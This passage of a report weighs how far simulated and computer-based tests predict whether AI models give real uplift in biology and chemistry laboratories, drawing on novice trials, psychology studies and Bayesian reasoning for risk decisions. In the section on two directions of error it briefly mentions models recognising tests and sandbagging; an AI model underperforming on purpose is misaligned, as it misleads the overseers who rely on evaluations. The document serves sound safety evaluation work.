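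The trial can't settle whether a model's reasoning can replace the user's, which is the important question for a test of AI models. If it could, users' reasoning ability should have mattered less in the AI group. The link between that ability and performance was only about 6% weaker there, but the interval runs from 61% weaker to more than twice as strong. The trial does suggest that good reasoning helps a person who is at the bench and can see the cells. A model that gives advice has to rely on that person to notice what matters and describe it.

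### A larger gain on the computer

In a second study, novices did much better with AI at biology tasks that needed no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 people difficult problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most did a single task, either with AI or without it. The models were from the same period as those in the Active Site trial.

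Novices with AI outscored novices without it on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, they averaged 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without AI. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. Everyone doing that task received the key scientific paper, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, part of the gain on other tasks came from finding the right information. An accidental omission from the instructions and some model refusals also affected this result.

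The study's main finding is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites this study and the Active Site trial, which found a ratio of 1.42, as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But the two figures may not be directly comparable. The 4.16 is apparently an odds ratio, since its interval (2.63 to 6.87) is labelled as one, while the 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, and the same results can look quite different on the two scales.

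| Result | Without AI | With AI | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based tasks, adjusted accuracy | about 5% | about 17% | 3.4 | 4.16 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The starting rate also limits how large a ratio can be. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even if every AI user had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.81. On the computer tasks, where the starting rate was 5%, the ratio could have reached 20.

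Measured by success rates, the gain on the computer was about 3.4-fold. Treating the 5% starting rate as exact gives an interval of about 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps the laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The difference between computer and bench is therefore probably real, but smaller than the gap between 4.16 and 1.42. Even on the same scale, the computer ratio would measure the accuracy of answers to questions, while the laboratory ratio would measure whether people completed physical work that took days or weeks.

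### Bad advice, poor questions or clumsy hands?

Hong and colleagues interpret their result as showing a gap between computer benchmarks and real usefulness. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, shows that some of the failures happened before any laboratory work. It focuses on the DNA task, in which participants had to use the sequences they were given to make a plan before they went to the bench.

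Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for this task. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The original analysis made nearly all the failures seem to have happened at the bench, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials. Many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right.

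The success rate at the bench was therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an unworkable plan, and some of them would probably have failed even with a workable one. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is generous, because people who chose a good plan may also have been more careful at the bench.

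This finding matters for invented-world tests because part of the failure was in reasoning about data rather than in hands-on skill. Planning from DNA sequences requires no bench work, so a computer-based test could have revealed the weakness. The models' high scores on biology questions evidently did not guarantee that they would get this step right for a novice.

Either the models or the users could have been at fault. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written prompts much less well. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so many users were not getting the models' best performance. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with AI averaged 0.253.

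The Active Site data are less clear about prompting. About 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. Those measures record how much people used AI, not how well, so poor prompting is still a plausible explanation.

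There is also some evidence that a lack of hands-on knowledge held people back. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows movements that are hard to describe. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA task still failed. But the trial also provides evidence against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge. People usually learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. Growing cells requires both, and more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor.

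The explanations may depend on one another. A novice who can't tell that a culture looks wrong won't ask about it, and one who doesn't understand a plan can't catch a model's mistake. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to report what was happening at the bench.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller study shows where this dependence on the user can go wrong. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1, which was already several months old when the Active Site trial began.

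Three of the five AI users succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one person in the internet group. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, although the paper's total for the internet group is one higher than these figures add up to. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so it is hard to say what either group could have done alone.

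The researchers' observations are more useful than their counts. In early sessions, they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button that didn't exist on their equipment. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but o1's answers were often so long that they slowed people down. An invented-world test gives the model an exact list of the controls, whereas at the bench the model may have to work out from a photograph or a vague description what the user's equipment can do.

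Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that future studies could deliberately mislabel samples or leave out ingredients, to create problems that are hard to diagnose without AI. Simulated worlds could include the same kinds of hidden fault. Researchers could then give the same fault to a model in a simulator and to a novice working with that model in a laboratory, and compare the results. This would be the most direct check on whether skill in a simulator carries over to the bench, but nobody seems to have done it.

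### Newer models and more skilled users

No published trial appears to have repeated the Active Site study with models from 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the original trial, and all the models it used are now well out of date. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of AI users to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Their forecasts before the first trial were far too high, but these newer ones could be too low because models have improved at the planning that many participants failed at.

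Time is a bigger obstacle to another trial than money. The first trial took four people more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. The METR post proposes separate trials about twice a year, which could show how far to trust the quicker tests that companies run on each model. It also warns that a trial can understate a model's usefulness, because people take time to learn to use a new model well, and others may later build tools that make it easier to use.

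Trials with experts have so far tested only written plans. Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans for recovering a virus, and those who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those who had only the internet. In a similar trial with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the average scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without, though none of the plans was judged fully workable. These gains in written plans are larger than the estimated gain for novices at the bench. An expert would be better than a novice at spotting bad advice and doing the physical work, so more of a model's ability might carry over to the bench. But an expert would also need less help.

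The newest safety tests are still mostly computer-based. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which Sequitur Research asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the results, all in simulation. The system card, which is the document that describes a model's safety testing, also includes an internal OpenAI test called Bio-Probe. The model reads about a planned experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. The 21 results come from seven academics who had not published them, so the model can't have read them.

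Bio-Probe therefore doesn't need an invented biology to stop a model from recalling the answer. Unlike an altered law, an unpublished result comes from a real, messy laboratory, and the model's knowledge of real biology still helps. But 21 results are too few to distinguish similar models, the model doesn't choose the experiments, and each result loses its value once somebody publishes it.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, with no distinct jump. These were benchmark results, and the Active Site trial is a reason not to assume that a rise, a fall or no change in scores carries over directly to the laboratory bench. A model could score the same as its predecessor on expert questions but give novices clearer and more reliable advice.

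OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, comes closer to what happens at the bench. It introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data that someone else has collected from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and failed runs. A novice with a capable model would need this kind of help, provided that the novice collects the right data.

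### When trained people or robots do the handling

The evidence that AI is useful is stronger when someone else supplies the hands-on skill. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that one of its models had improved a laboratory procedure for copying DNA, and the Stanford scientists who made AI-designed viruses in 2026 showed that such designs can work when specialists carry them out. But even professionals seem to gain less from AI in laboratory work than in desk work. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it with laboratory work.

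Robots could take over some of the handling. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a laboratory robot and its instruments. The researchers still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results against each criterion.

### No equivalent trial in chemistry

All the laboratory trials described here are in biology, and no comparable public trial seems to exist for chemistry. The biology results can't be applied directly to chemistry. Written procedures usually convey more in chemistry than in biology, so a model's advice might carry over to the bench better. But a mistake that would only kill a cell culture in biology can injure a novice chemist.

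Researchers could run a similar trial with a harmless product, measuring its yield and purity instead of counting living cells. ChemDeduce could provide a matching computer-based test, because its 200 chemicals are real and some are safe enough for a beginner to identify at a bench. Until someone runs such a trial, there is no direct evidence of how much a model's skill in simulated chemistry would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

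## What do studies of people show about tests in artificial worlds?

In the Active Site trial, novices who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. Psychologists were making similar comparisons long before that trial, using the artificial research problems they have given people since the 1950s. *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning* (Dunbar and Klahr, 2012) describes an early one from Jerome Bruner's group at Harvard. People saw a card with coloured shapes and had to work out a hidden rule by choosing more cards. Each choice was a small experiment, and the experimenter's yes or no was the result. Later tasks were much closer to today's invented worlds, and some researchers checked whether people who did well on these tasks also did well at real work.

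### Running a simulated shirt company

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied how people cope with problems that have many connected variables, keep changing and are partly hidden. Psychologists test this with "microworlds", computer simulations that a person explores and tries to control. In Tailorshop, a well-known microworld, the player runs a shirt company for 12 simulated months and tries to increase its value. The player can see 21 of the 24 variables and set 12 of them, such as spending on advertising, but has to discover how they affect one another.

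Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, tested 158 employees of various companies around Heidelberg. The employees played Tailorshop and a second microworld, in which they flew a spaceship, and took a pattern test from the same family as the one in the Active Site trial. Their supervisors rated their job performance. The main Tailorshop score was the number of months in which a player's company gained value. Tailorshop was hard, and the average player had a gain in fewer than three of the game's last 11 months.

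| Correlation with… | Tailorshop | Spaceship | Pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's rating | 0.19 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Income | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Pattern test | 0.31 | 0.55 | – |

Of the six correlations with ratings and income, only the 0.19 is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.34. If both scores follow bell curves, an employee in the top half on Tailorshop has a 56% chance of a rating in the top half, compared with 50% for an employee picked at random. A correlation of 0.19 is some help to an employer with many applicants, but it is far below Vaccaro and colleagues' threshold of about 0.5.

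The ratings may partly explain this result, because no test can accurately predict a poor measure of performance. The employees ranged from shop workers to managers, but their ratings had almost no relationship with their income.

But the choice of game and scoring made a big difference. Both microworlds gave very consistent scores, with reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 means no random error. Yet the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.31, so each game must have measured something that the other didn't. Danner and colleagues also scored Tailorshop by the total change in the company's value. This second score correlated with the first at just 0.13, although both came from the same people playing the same game. It also did not significantly predict the ratings. A model's score in an invented world could likewise be very repeatable and still poorly predict its score in another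 world or under another scoring rule.

Psychologists have also argued about whether microworlds measure anything more than intelligence. Dörner thought the ability they measure was independent of intelligence, because early studies found only weak links between the two. Danner and colleagues cite a 1991 review in which the correlations ranged from −0.52 to 0.46, and a later study that put the correlation between the underlying abilities at 0.84. Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015) report in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, a meta-analysis of almost four decades of research, that theorists have proposed everything from completely separate abilities to identical ones.

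The dispute resembles the one about general capability in AI models, and Danner and colleagues' data give some support for running the extra test. After they adjusted for the pattern test, Tailorshop's correlation with the ratings was 0.22, so the game provided information that the intelligence test did not. The spaceship game was more closely related to intelligence and didn't significantly predict the ratings.

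The correlation of 0.19 among employees is compatible with the 0.83 across models in SciLaws-Bench. Both versions of SciLaws-Bench ask for a formula, whereas running a simulated company has little in common with serving customers in a shop. The 14 models also ranged from very weak to very strong, while Danner and colleagues tested only adults with jobs, and a narrower range of ability usually lowers a correlation. The employee result is therefore most relevant for comparing models of similar ability or predicting work that looks very different from the test.

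### General skills and knowledge of a field

Danner and colleagues' data show how well a score predicts performance but not which skills carry over. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, compared three groups on one research problem: four psychologists who specialized in memory, six psychologists from other areas with equally strong publication records, and 30 undergraduates, divided by their scores on a mathematics test.

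Participants had to explain why people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions, and they received two theories. One was that people's surroundings and mood shift over time, so spaced sessions tie a memory to a wider range of contexts. The other was that people forget something more slowly if they met it at long intervals, because the mind adjusts its rate of forgetting to those gaps. In a simulated laboratory, participants could set six variables, predict the results and then see them with a little random error. The simulator's hidden model of memory contradicted the first theory and broadly agreed with the second.

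| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Students, higher maths scores | Students, lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories when designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of choosing poor settings | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged a theory only by personal opinion | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Average number of experiments | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

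The two groups of psychologists were equally good at the general skills, such as choosing settings far enough apart to show an effect and judging theories by evidence. The students were much worse, and mathematical ability made little overall difference. This suggests that people learn these skills by doing research, not from intelligence alone.

The memory researchers had an advantage when choosing an experiment required knowledge of the field. For example, they varied the type of memory test more often, because they knew it often affects results in their field. All four worked out that the first theory was wrong, while far fewer of the other participants did.

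The students were more likely than the psychologists to accept the second theory, which was closer to the simulator's hidden model. The psychologists were more hesitant because they had noticed results that the theory couldn't explain. Scoring only whether people accepted the better theory would have put the students ahead on that question. Invented-world tests that score only the final answer could likewise underrate a cautious model.

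There were only ten experts, all psychologists, so the general skills might not extend to more distant fields. Schunn and Anderson describe an earlier study in which chemists did no better than undergraduates on a problem about Soviet agriculture. In another earlier study, by Schraagen, psychologists from various areas designed experiments on what people taste when they drink cola. Those who didn't specialize in the senses were as systematic as those who did, but their designs were often unlikely to work for practical reasons.

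In an invented world, every model is in the position of the psychologists from other areas. Such a world can test the general skills well, but in real biology a model may also know which variables tend to matter, as the memory researchers did. Or, like the psychologists in Schraagen's study, the model might propose logical experiments that fail for reasons no paper mentions.

Schunn and Anderson concluded in 1999 that fairly general programs could automate substantial parts of scientific reasoning, and current models' results in invented worlds support that conclusion. Schunn and Anderson also warned that their task did not test knowledge of earlier theories and experiments, which scientists probably need.

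### Surprises in a simulation and in real laboratories

Kevin Dunbar studied both a simulated biology problem and working biologists. *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (Dunbar, 1989) describes the simulation, in which 20 undergraduates had to rediscover how certain genes in a bacterium control others, a finding that had won a Nobel Prize. They first learned about genes that switch other genes on, then had to explain a new set in which the controlling genes kept other genes off until a nutrient arrived.

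All 20 students began by looking for a gene that switched the others on, but there wasn't one. Six reinterpreted their results until the results seemed to show one, and settled on a gene that did nothing. Seven kept trying new combinations and eventually gave up. The other seven started asking why their results were so strange, and five of those found the answer. The successful students did not run significantly more experiments or take significantly longer than the others. Models in Unsatz failed in a similar way: they usually had enough data but the wrong structure.

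Dunbar then added a gene that did switch the others on, which should have made the problem harder. But 14 of 20 new students now found the genes that kept others switched off, and they needed an average of 38 minutes instead of 60. Most first found the gene they were looking for and only then tried to explain the leftover results. So the low score in the first study came largely from the students' goal rather than from an inability to reason about inhibition.

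Dunbar later spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories, recording their weekly meetings. Scientists there responded to surprises very differently, according to his *How scientists think*. At four meetings of one laboratory, they discussed 40 results they had made predictions about, and 18 were unexpected. Ten of the 18 contradicted the scientists' hypothesis, and eight of those ten led to a new one. The unexpected results also prompted 176 exchanges, compared with 23 for the expected ones.

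The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an artificial task, because the scientists were also far more experienced than the students. Dunbar found that even these scientists ignored surprising results that came early in a project and challenged only a minor assumption. The students were in much the same position, since their problem was new and they had no strong reason to believe their first guess.

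Scientists in the laboratories also had help from colleagues and from knowledge of related work, both of which the simulation lacked. When a scientist studying HIV presented 11 conclusions, others at the meeting narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. Scientists also used 99 analogies in 16 meetings, all but two of them from biology. Most of the biological ones compared different organisms, and a model trained on the biology literature could probably make such comparisons. But 22 drew on the laboratory's own earlier experiments, which a model can't use unless someone describes them to it.

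Models differ from Dunbar's students in many ways, but the two versions of his task are a good reason to vary an invented world before drawing conclusions from a failure. If a model fails to find a hidden mechanism, testers could rerun the test with a different goal or add a second model as a critic. A large improvement would mean that the first score understated what the model can do with a better prompt or a critic.

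### Can a simulation replace the hands-on version?

American education researchers compared simulated and hands-on versions of the same science tasks because simulations could be a cheaper way to test practical skill. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) reports on 186 fifth and sixth graders who had to find out which paper towel absorbed the most water, which electrical parts were inside six sealed boxes, and which conditions sow bugs preferred.

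The researchers measured performance by watching the pupils work, reading their notebooks, giving them a computer simulation and asking short written questions. The paper towel task had no computer version because they could not simulate the towels adequately.

Trained markers agreed well with one another, but pupils' results varied greatly from task to task. Some of this variation comes from tasks being harder for everyone, which doesn't affect a ranking. The bigger problem is person-by-task variation, where one pupil beats another on circuits but loses on sow bugs. If V_p is the variance in pupils' overall ability, V_pt is the person-by-task variance (including leftover chance error) and n is the number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking is

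G = V_p / (V_p + V_pt/n)

A common target for G is 0.8, which requires n = 4 × V_pt/V_p tasks. In a hypothetical class where V_pt is three times V_p, one task gives a reliability of only 0.25, and reaching 0.8 takes 12 tasks. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that a reliable score needs many tasks, both for primary school science and mathematics and for military job performance.

People assessing danger often want to know whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, not just how it ranks. Differences in task difficulty then count as error too, because an easy set of tasks raises every score. If the variance in difficulty were twice V_p in the same example, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 20 tasks. Differences in difficulty may be the larger problem for AI models, since they explained about half of the variation in Unsatz, while models' particular strengths explained only 6%.

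Adding tasks doesn't help with the researchers' other main finding, which was that the four ways of measuring performance did not give equivalent results. Shavelson, Baxter and Pine likewise found that a pupil's performance depended on whether the task was hands-on, simulated or on paper, which limits how far one version can replace another. With V_pm for the variance from pupils doing unusually well or badly with a particular method, and V_ptm for what remains, the formula for a test that uses one method becomes

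G = V_p / (V_p + V_pm + (V_pt + V_ptm)/n)

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero but V_pm stays the same. If V_pm were half of V_p, even an unlimited number of simulated tasks could not raise G above 0.67.

Rosenquist, Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo (2000), in *On the "Exchangeability" of Hands-On and Computer-Simulated Science Performance Assessments*, considered five explanations for why simulated and hands-on scores disagreed, but did not establish the cause. They ruled out unfamiliarity with computers, because the pupils used them in class. They also ruled out the possibility that pupils saw the simulated task as a different kind of problem. If the two versions had tested different abilities, a pupil's hands-on scores from two occasions should have agreed better with each other than with the simulated scores, but the data did not fit that pattern.

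That left partial knowledge as a possible explanation, alone or combined with the method. A pupil who half understands circuits may solve a box one day and fail the next, whatever the format. Rosenquist and colleagues hoped to test this with high school physics students, who should have understood circuits properly, but these students were no better than the younger pupils.

If partial knowledge is the reason, the gap should be smaller for a model that fully understands the science. Testers would also have to repeat the tasks in each format before attributing a difference in results to the simulation, because models' results vary between runs too, and a single run of each could make two equivalent tests look different.

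### What changes when a model takes the test

All these studies could assume that their participants had ordinary physical abilities and experience. Someone who runs a simulated company well can also walk through a real factory and notice that a machine has stopped. The pupils who investigated simulated sow bugs could see and handle real objects, and knew what "damp" feels like. A model can get a high score without such abilities or experience, so a positive correlation among people can't be applied directly to models.

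Ordinary abilities are also less predictable in models than in people. An employer can assume that an applicant who designs good experiments can describe the equipment in front of them. That assumption would have been wrong about the version of ChatGPT that kept directing Los Alamos volunteers to a button that wasn't there. Tests for models therefore have to check basic skills that tests for people can safely omit.

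Today's models may have learned the rules of Tailorshop and Dunbar's simulation in training, because Funke published Tailorshop's equations in 1983 and the gene mechanism in Dunbar's simulation is in biology textbooks. Test designers who want to reuse these psychologists' tasks would have to alter the rules first.

The sizes of the correlations in these studies therefore don't apply to models. The 0.19 correlation from Heidelberg, for example, depends on who took part, what jobs they had and how supervisors rated them. Schunn and Anderson's division between general skills and knowledge of a field probably does apply to models, because it depends on what a research problem requires. But models and people may differ in which of the two is harder for them.

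Shavelson and colleagues' formulas hold for any test-taker, although researchers would have to estimate the variances again for models. Testing on many tasks is much easier with models than with schoolchildren, since a company can run a model through hundreds of invented worlds and make the task-to-task error very small. Estimating V_pm is harder, because it requires bench results for several models separately. The Active Site trial gave each AI user models from three companies at once, so it can't supply those results or show whether the model that scores best in a simulation also helps most in a laboratory.

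## What should a high or a low score change in an assessment of danger?

Nobody has yet collected the experimental results that would show how well an invented-world score predicts a model's usefulness in a laboratory. Companies and governments still have to decide how to treat each new model, so anyone who uses such a score has to allow for the ways it could mislead them.

### Two directions of error

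A high score may overstate danger. A model that finds most of the laws in a set of invented worlds can form hypotheses and choose experiments when somebody else has set the question and the instruments mostly work. The score doesn't measure whether the model knows which published methods specialists distrust, follows a field's unstated conventions, or can talk a beginner through a delicate procedure. In the Active Site trial, novices gained much less at the bench than experts had expected from the models' written test scores.

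A low score may understate danger, because a model can use all of its recalled knowledge in real hazardous research. When a test alters a familiar law, that knowledge hurts the model's performance, as the SCIGAME results showed.

Most of these tests also make the model do work that a person could do for it. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra on real laws from recent papers and found that it recovered the exact equation in 6.9% of attempts when it chose its own experiments, but in 20.8% when the testers gave it four observations. A trained scientist who plans the experiments and uses the model only for analysis could therefore get more help from it than the 6.9% figure suggests.

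Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. SecureBio describes test scores as typically lower bounds, since better software, extra training or better prompts can raise them. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and hide what it can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have observed models underperforming in evaluations, a pattern called "sandbagging". A world with made-up physics is probably easier to recognize as a test than a question about ordinary laboratory work.

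SecureBio considers it far worse to underestimate a model than to overestimate it. An underestimate could result in a catastrophe, while an overestimate may mean that legitimate scientists lose access to a useful tool.

### How much should a pass or a fail count?

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should move an estimate. The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

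Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model could substantially help with hazardous research. Suppose too that 95% of models with this ability pass an invented-world test, and that 60% of models without it also pass because they reason well, even though they don't know enough about real laboratory work to help substantially.

Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the ability and 700 don't. The test passes 285 of the models with the ability and 420 of those without it. Models with the ability therefore make up 285 of the 705 passes (40%) and 15 of the 295 failures (5%). A pass raises the estimated probability that a model has the ability from 30% to 40%, and a fail lowers it to 5%.

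This makes the test look much better at ruling danger out than at confirming it, but only because nearly all the able models pass. If altered laws and poor prompting made a third of the able models fail, they would account for 99 of the 379 failures, and a model that failed would still have an estimated 26% chance of being able.

| Able models that pass | Other models that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
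|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| 67% | 60% | 32% | 26% |
| 95% | 20% | 67% | 3% |

The last row shows what a harder test might achieve. If designers added silent failures and drifting instruments, fewer models without practical ability might pass, so a pass would be stronger evidence of that ability. This would work only if models with the ability still passed almost as often, which is hard to check without knowing which models have it.

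When a model fails a second test, an assessor can apply the rule again only if the two tests miss able models for unrelated reasons. With the figures in the top row, two fails would then reduce the estimate to about 0.7%. If one badly written prompt spoiled both results, the second fail adds almost nothing and the estimate should stay near 5%.

In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) calls the step from a score to a wider ability the "transferability assumption" and argues that the field often leaves it unexamined. Under the check Kalaitzidis proposes, a test fails if a system without the claimed ability can pass it, or if the test can't single out a system that has the ability. The pass rates in the table measure both faults. Kalaitzidis wants tests to detect the mechanism behind an ability, but an assessor of danger mostly cares about results, so a model that gives reliable help by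 an unexpected route should count as able.

### When a result changes the decision

A changed estimate matters only if it leads to a different decision. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, C the cost of protections that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the harm that the protections would be expected to prevent if the model does have it. The protections are worth having when

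p × L > C, or p > C/L

If L is ten times C, the threshold is 10%. An assessor who starts at 30% would already apply the protections, so a pass would not change the decision. A fail on the test in the top row lowers the estimate to 5% and would justify removing the protections, but a fail on the test in the middle row would not. If L is a hundred times C, the threshold is 1%, and no result in the table would justify removing the protections.

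Developers have already taken precautions without proof of danger. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety document for a 2025 product, reports that the company treated the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections in 2025 because they couldn't rule out such help.

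For known weapons, then, a high invented-world score would rarely change what these companies do. It would matter more where a company has not yet applied its strictest protections, such as those against entirely new threats. A high score there would be a good reason to run slower, more expensive tests before release. Skipping those tests because of a low score would be hard to justify without evidence that capable models rarely fail the invented-world test.

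### The case for weak but cheap evidence

SecureBio ranks theoretical arguments as the weakest evidence; they persuaded people to start working on the problem but don't convince sceptics. Computer-based tests, from multiple-choice exams to agents working in a simulated research environment, come next, below laboratory uplift studies. An actual incident ranks highest, but even that might not be conclusive, since investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without AI.

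Invented-world tests belong in the tier of computer-based tests, but where they rank within it is less clear. SecureBio gives more weight to tests that are closer to the feared harm, so it rates a task about redesigning a real pathogen's genome above a college virology exam. An invented-world test requires more reasoning than the exam but is less related to any particular harm.

SecureBio defends computer-based tests mainly on cost. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model, while an uplift study large enough to give a clear result costs millions. The difference can be smaller, as METR's figures for LAB-Bench and the Active Site trial showed, but a benchmark is far quicker to run again.

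SecureBio also argues that cheap tests can rule capabilities out. If a model does badly despite a serious effort to get its best performance, and clearly lacks knowledge needed to cause a particular harm, it is less likely to pose that risk. This argument suits knowledge exams better than invented-world tests. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses lacks knowledge that a novice would need from it. But a model that can't discover an altered law of gravity may still know a great deal about viruses, so its failure is mainly evidence about whether it could help create new threats.

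### The case for counting only physical trials

SecureBio sets out an argument against benchmarks and then answers it. Critics want to know whether AI makes people more successful at dangerous work, and they argue that computer-based tests don't measure the obstacles such people meet in practice. They conclude that only studies of success in a real laboratory can show how AI changes the risk and persuade the people who have to act on it.

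The recent review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a complete laboratory project. *BioTIER* (2026) introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. It also finds a gap between measured knowledge and laboratory capability, and calls for rigorous validation in the laboratory.

SecureBio replies that physical trials can be wrong too. A trial with too few people, unsuitable participants or badly chosen tasks may fail to detect a real risk, and readers may wrongly conclude that there is none. The Active Site trial had little chance of detecting even a near doubling of its main success rate. People may also dismiss a well-run trial of novices if they are worried about people with some experience. SecureBio expects researchers to repeat large trials perhaps once a year, far less often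 than companies release models.

One reader of SecureBio's post pointed out that a positive result should last. If one model gives people real help, a more capable successor presumably does too. The same reasoning implies that a negative result, which is the kind that would reassure an assessor, no longer holds once a better model appears.

NTI (2026), which runs a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, states that evaluations of capability, safeguards and human uplift do not directly measure biological risk. The risk also depends on who wants to cause harm and what else stands in their way, which even a perfect uplift trial would not measure. Physical trials are therefore indirect evidence too, so an assessor who dismissed other evidence for being indirect would have to dismiss them as well. Laboratory results deserve more weight,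 as critics argue, but an assessor who ignored everything else would have no information specific to most new models on the day of release.

### What the International AI Safety Report adds

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They think tests often overstate usefulness, partly because models have seen the questions in training and partly because the tasks are narrow. Invented worlds whose rules stay secret largely remove the first cause, but do little to make the tasks less narrow.

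A benchmark can miss an important difference between models. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A change in how a model talks to people could similarly affect how much it helps a novice without affecting its score in an invented world, where it interacts only with a simulator.

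Bengio and colleagues say it's unclear whether evaluations in biology and chemistry underestimate or overestimate risk, because most examine one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several AI systems. They also describe a dilemma for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act on weak evidence but may leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. This description seems fair, but it doesn't tell an assessor how much weight to give any particular test.

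### Does anyone use these scores in safety decisions?

No developer or government institute appears to have published a safety decision based on an invented-world score. ARIA, a government agency, has its own invented worlds, but it used them to consider how useful AI-run laboratories might be in the research it funds.

Companies use other evidence when deciding whether to release a model. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, for example, Anthropic had experts and non-experts try to plan attacks with the model's help, ran uplift trials, and organized an exercise in which biologists and language-model specialists worked together on a defence against an engineered crop disease. It also ran automated tests on virology, DNA screening, virus shells and RNA. The RNA test is the closest of these to an invented-world test. It is a "black-box" task in modelling and designing sequences, with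 57 people for comparison.

Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. The company cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Much of this evidence was the opinion of a few people, who didn't always agree. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much the model helped, two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

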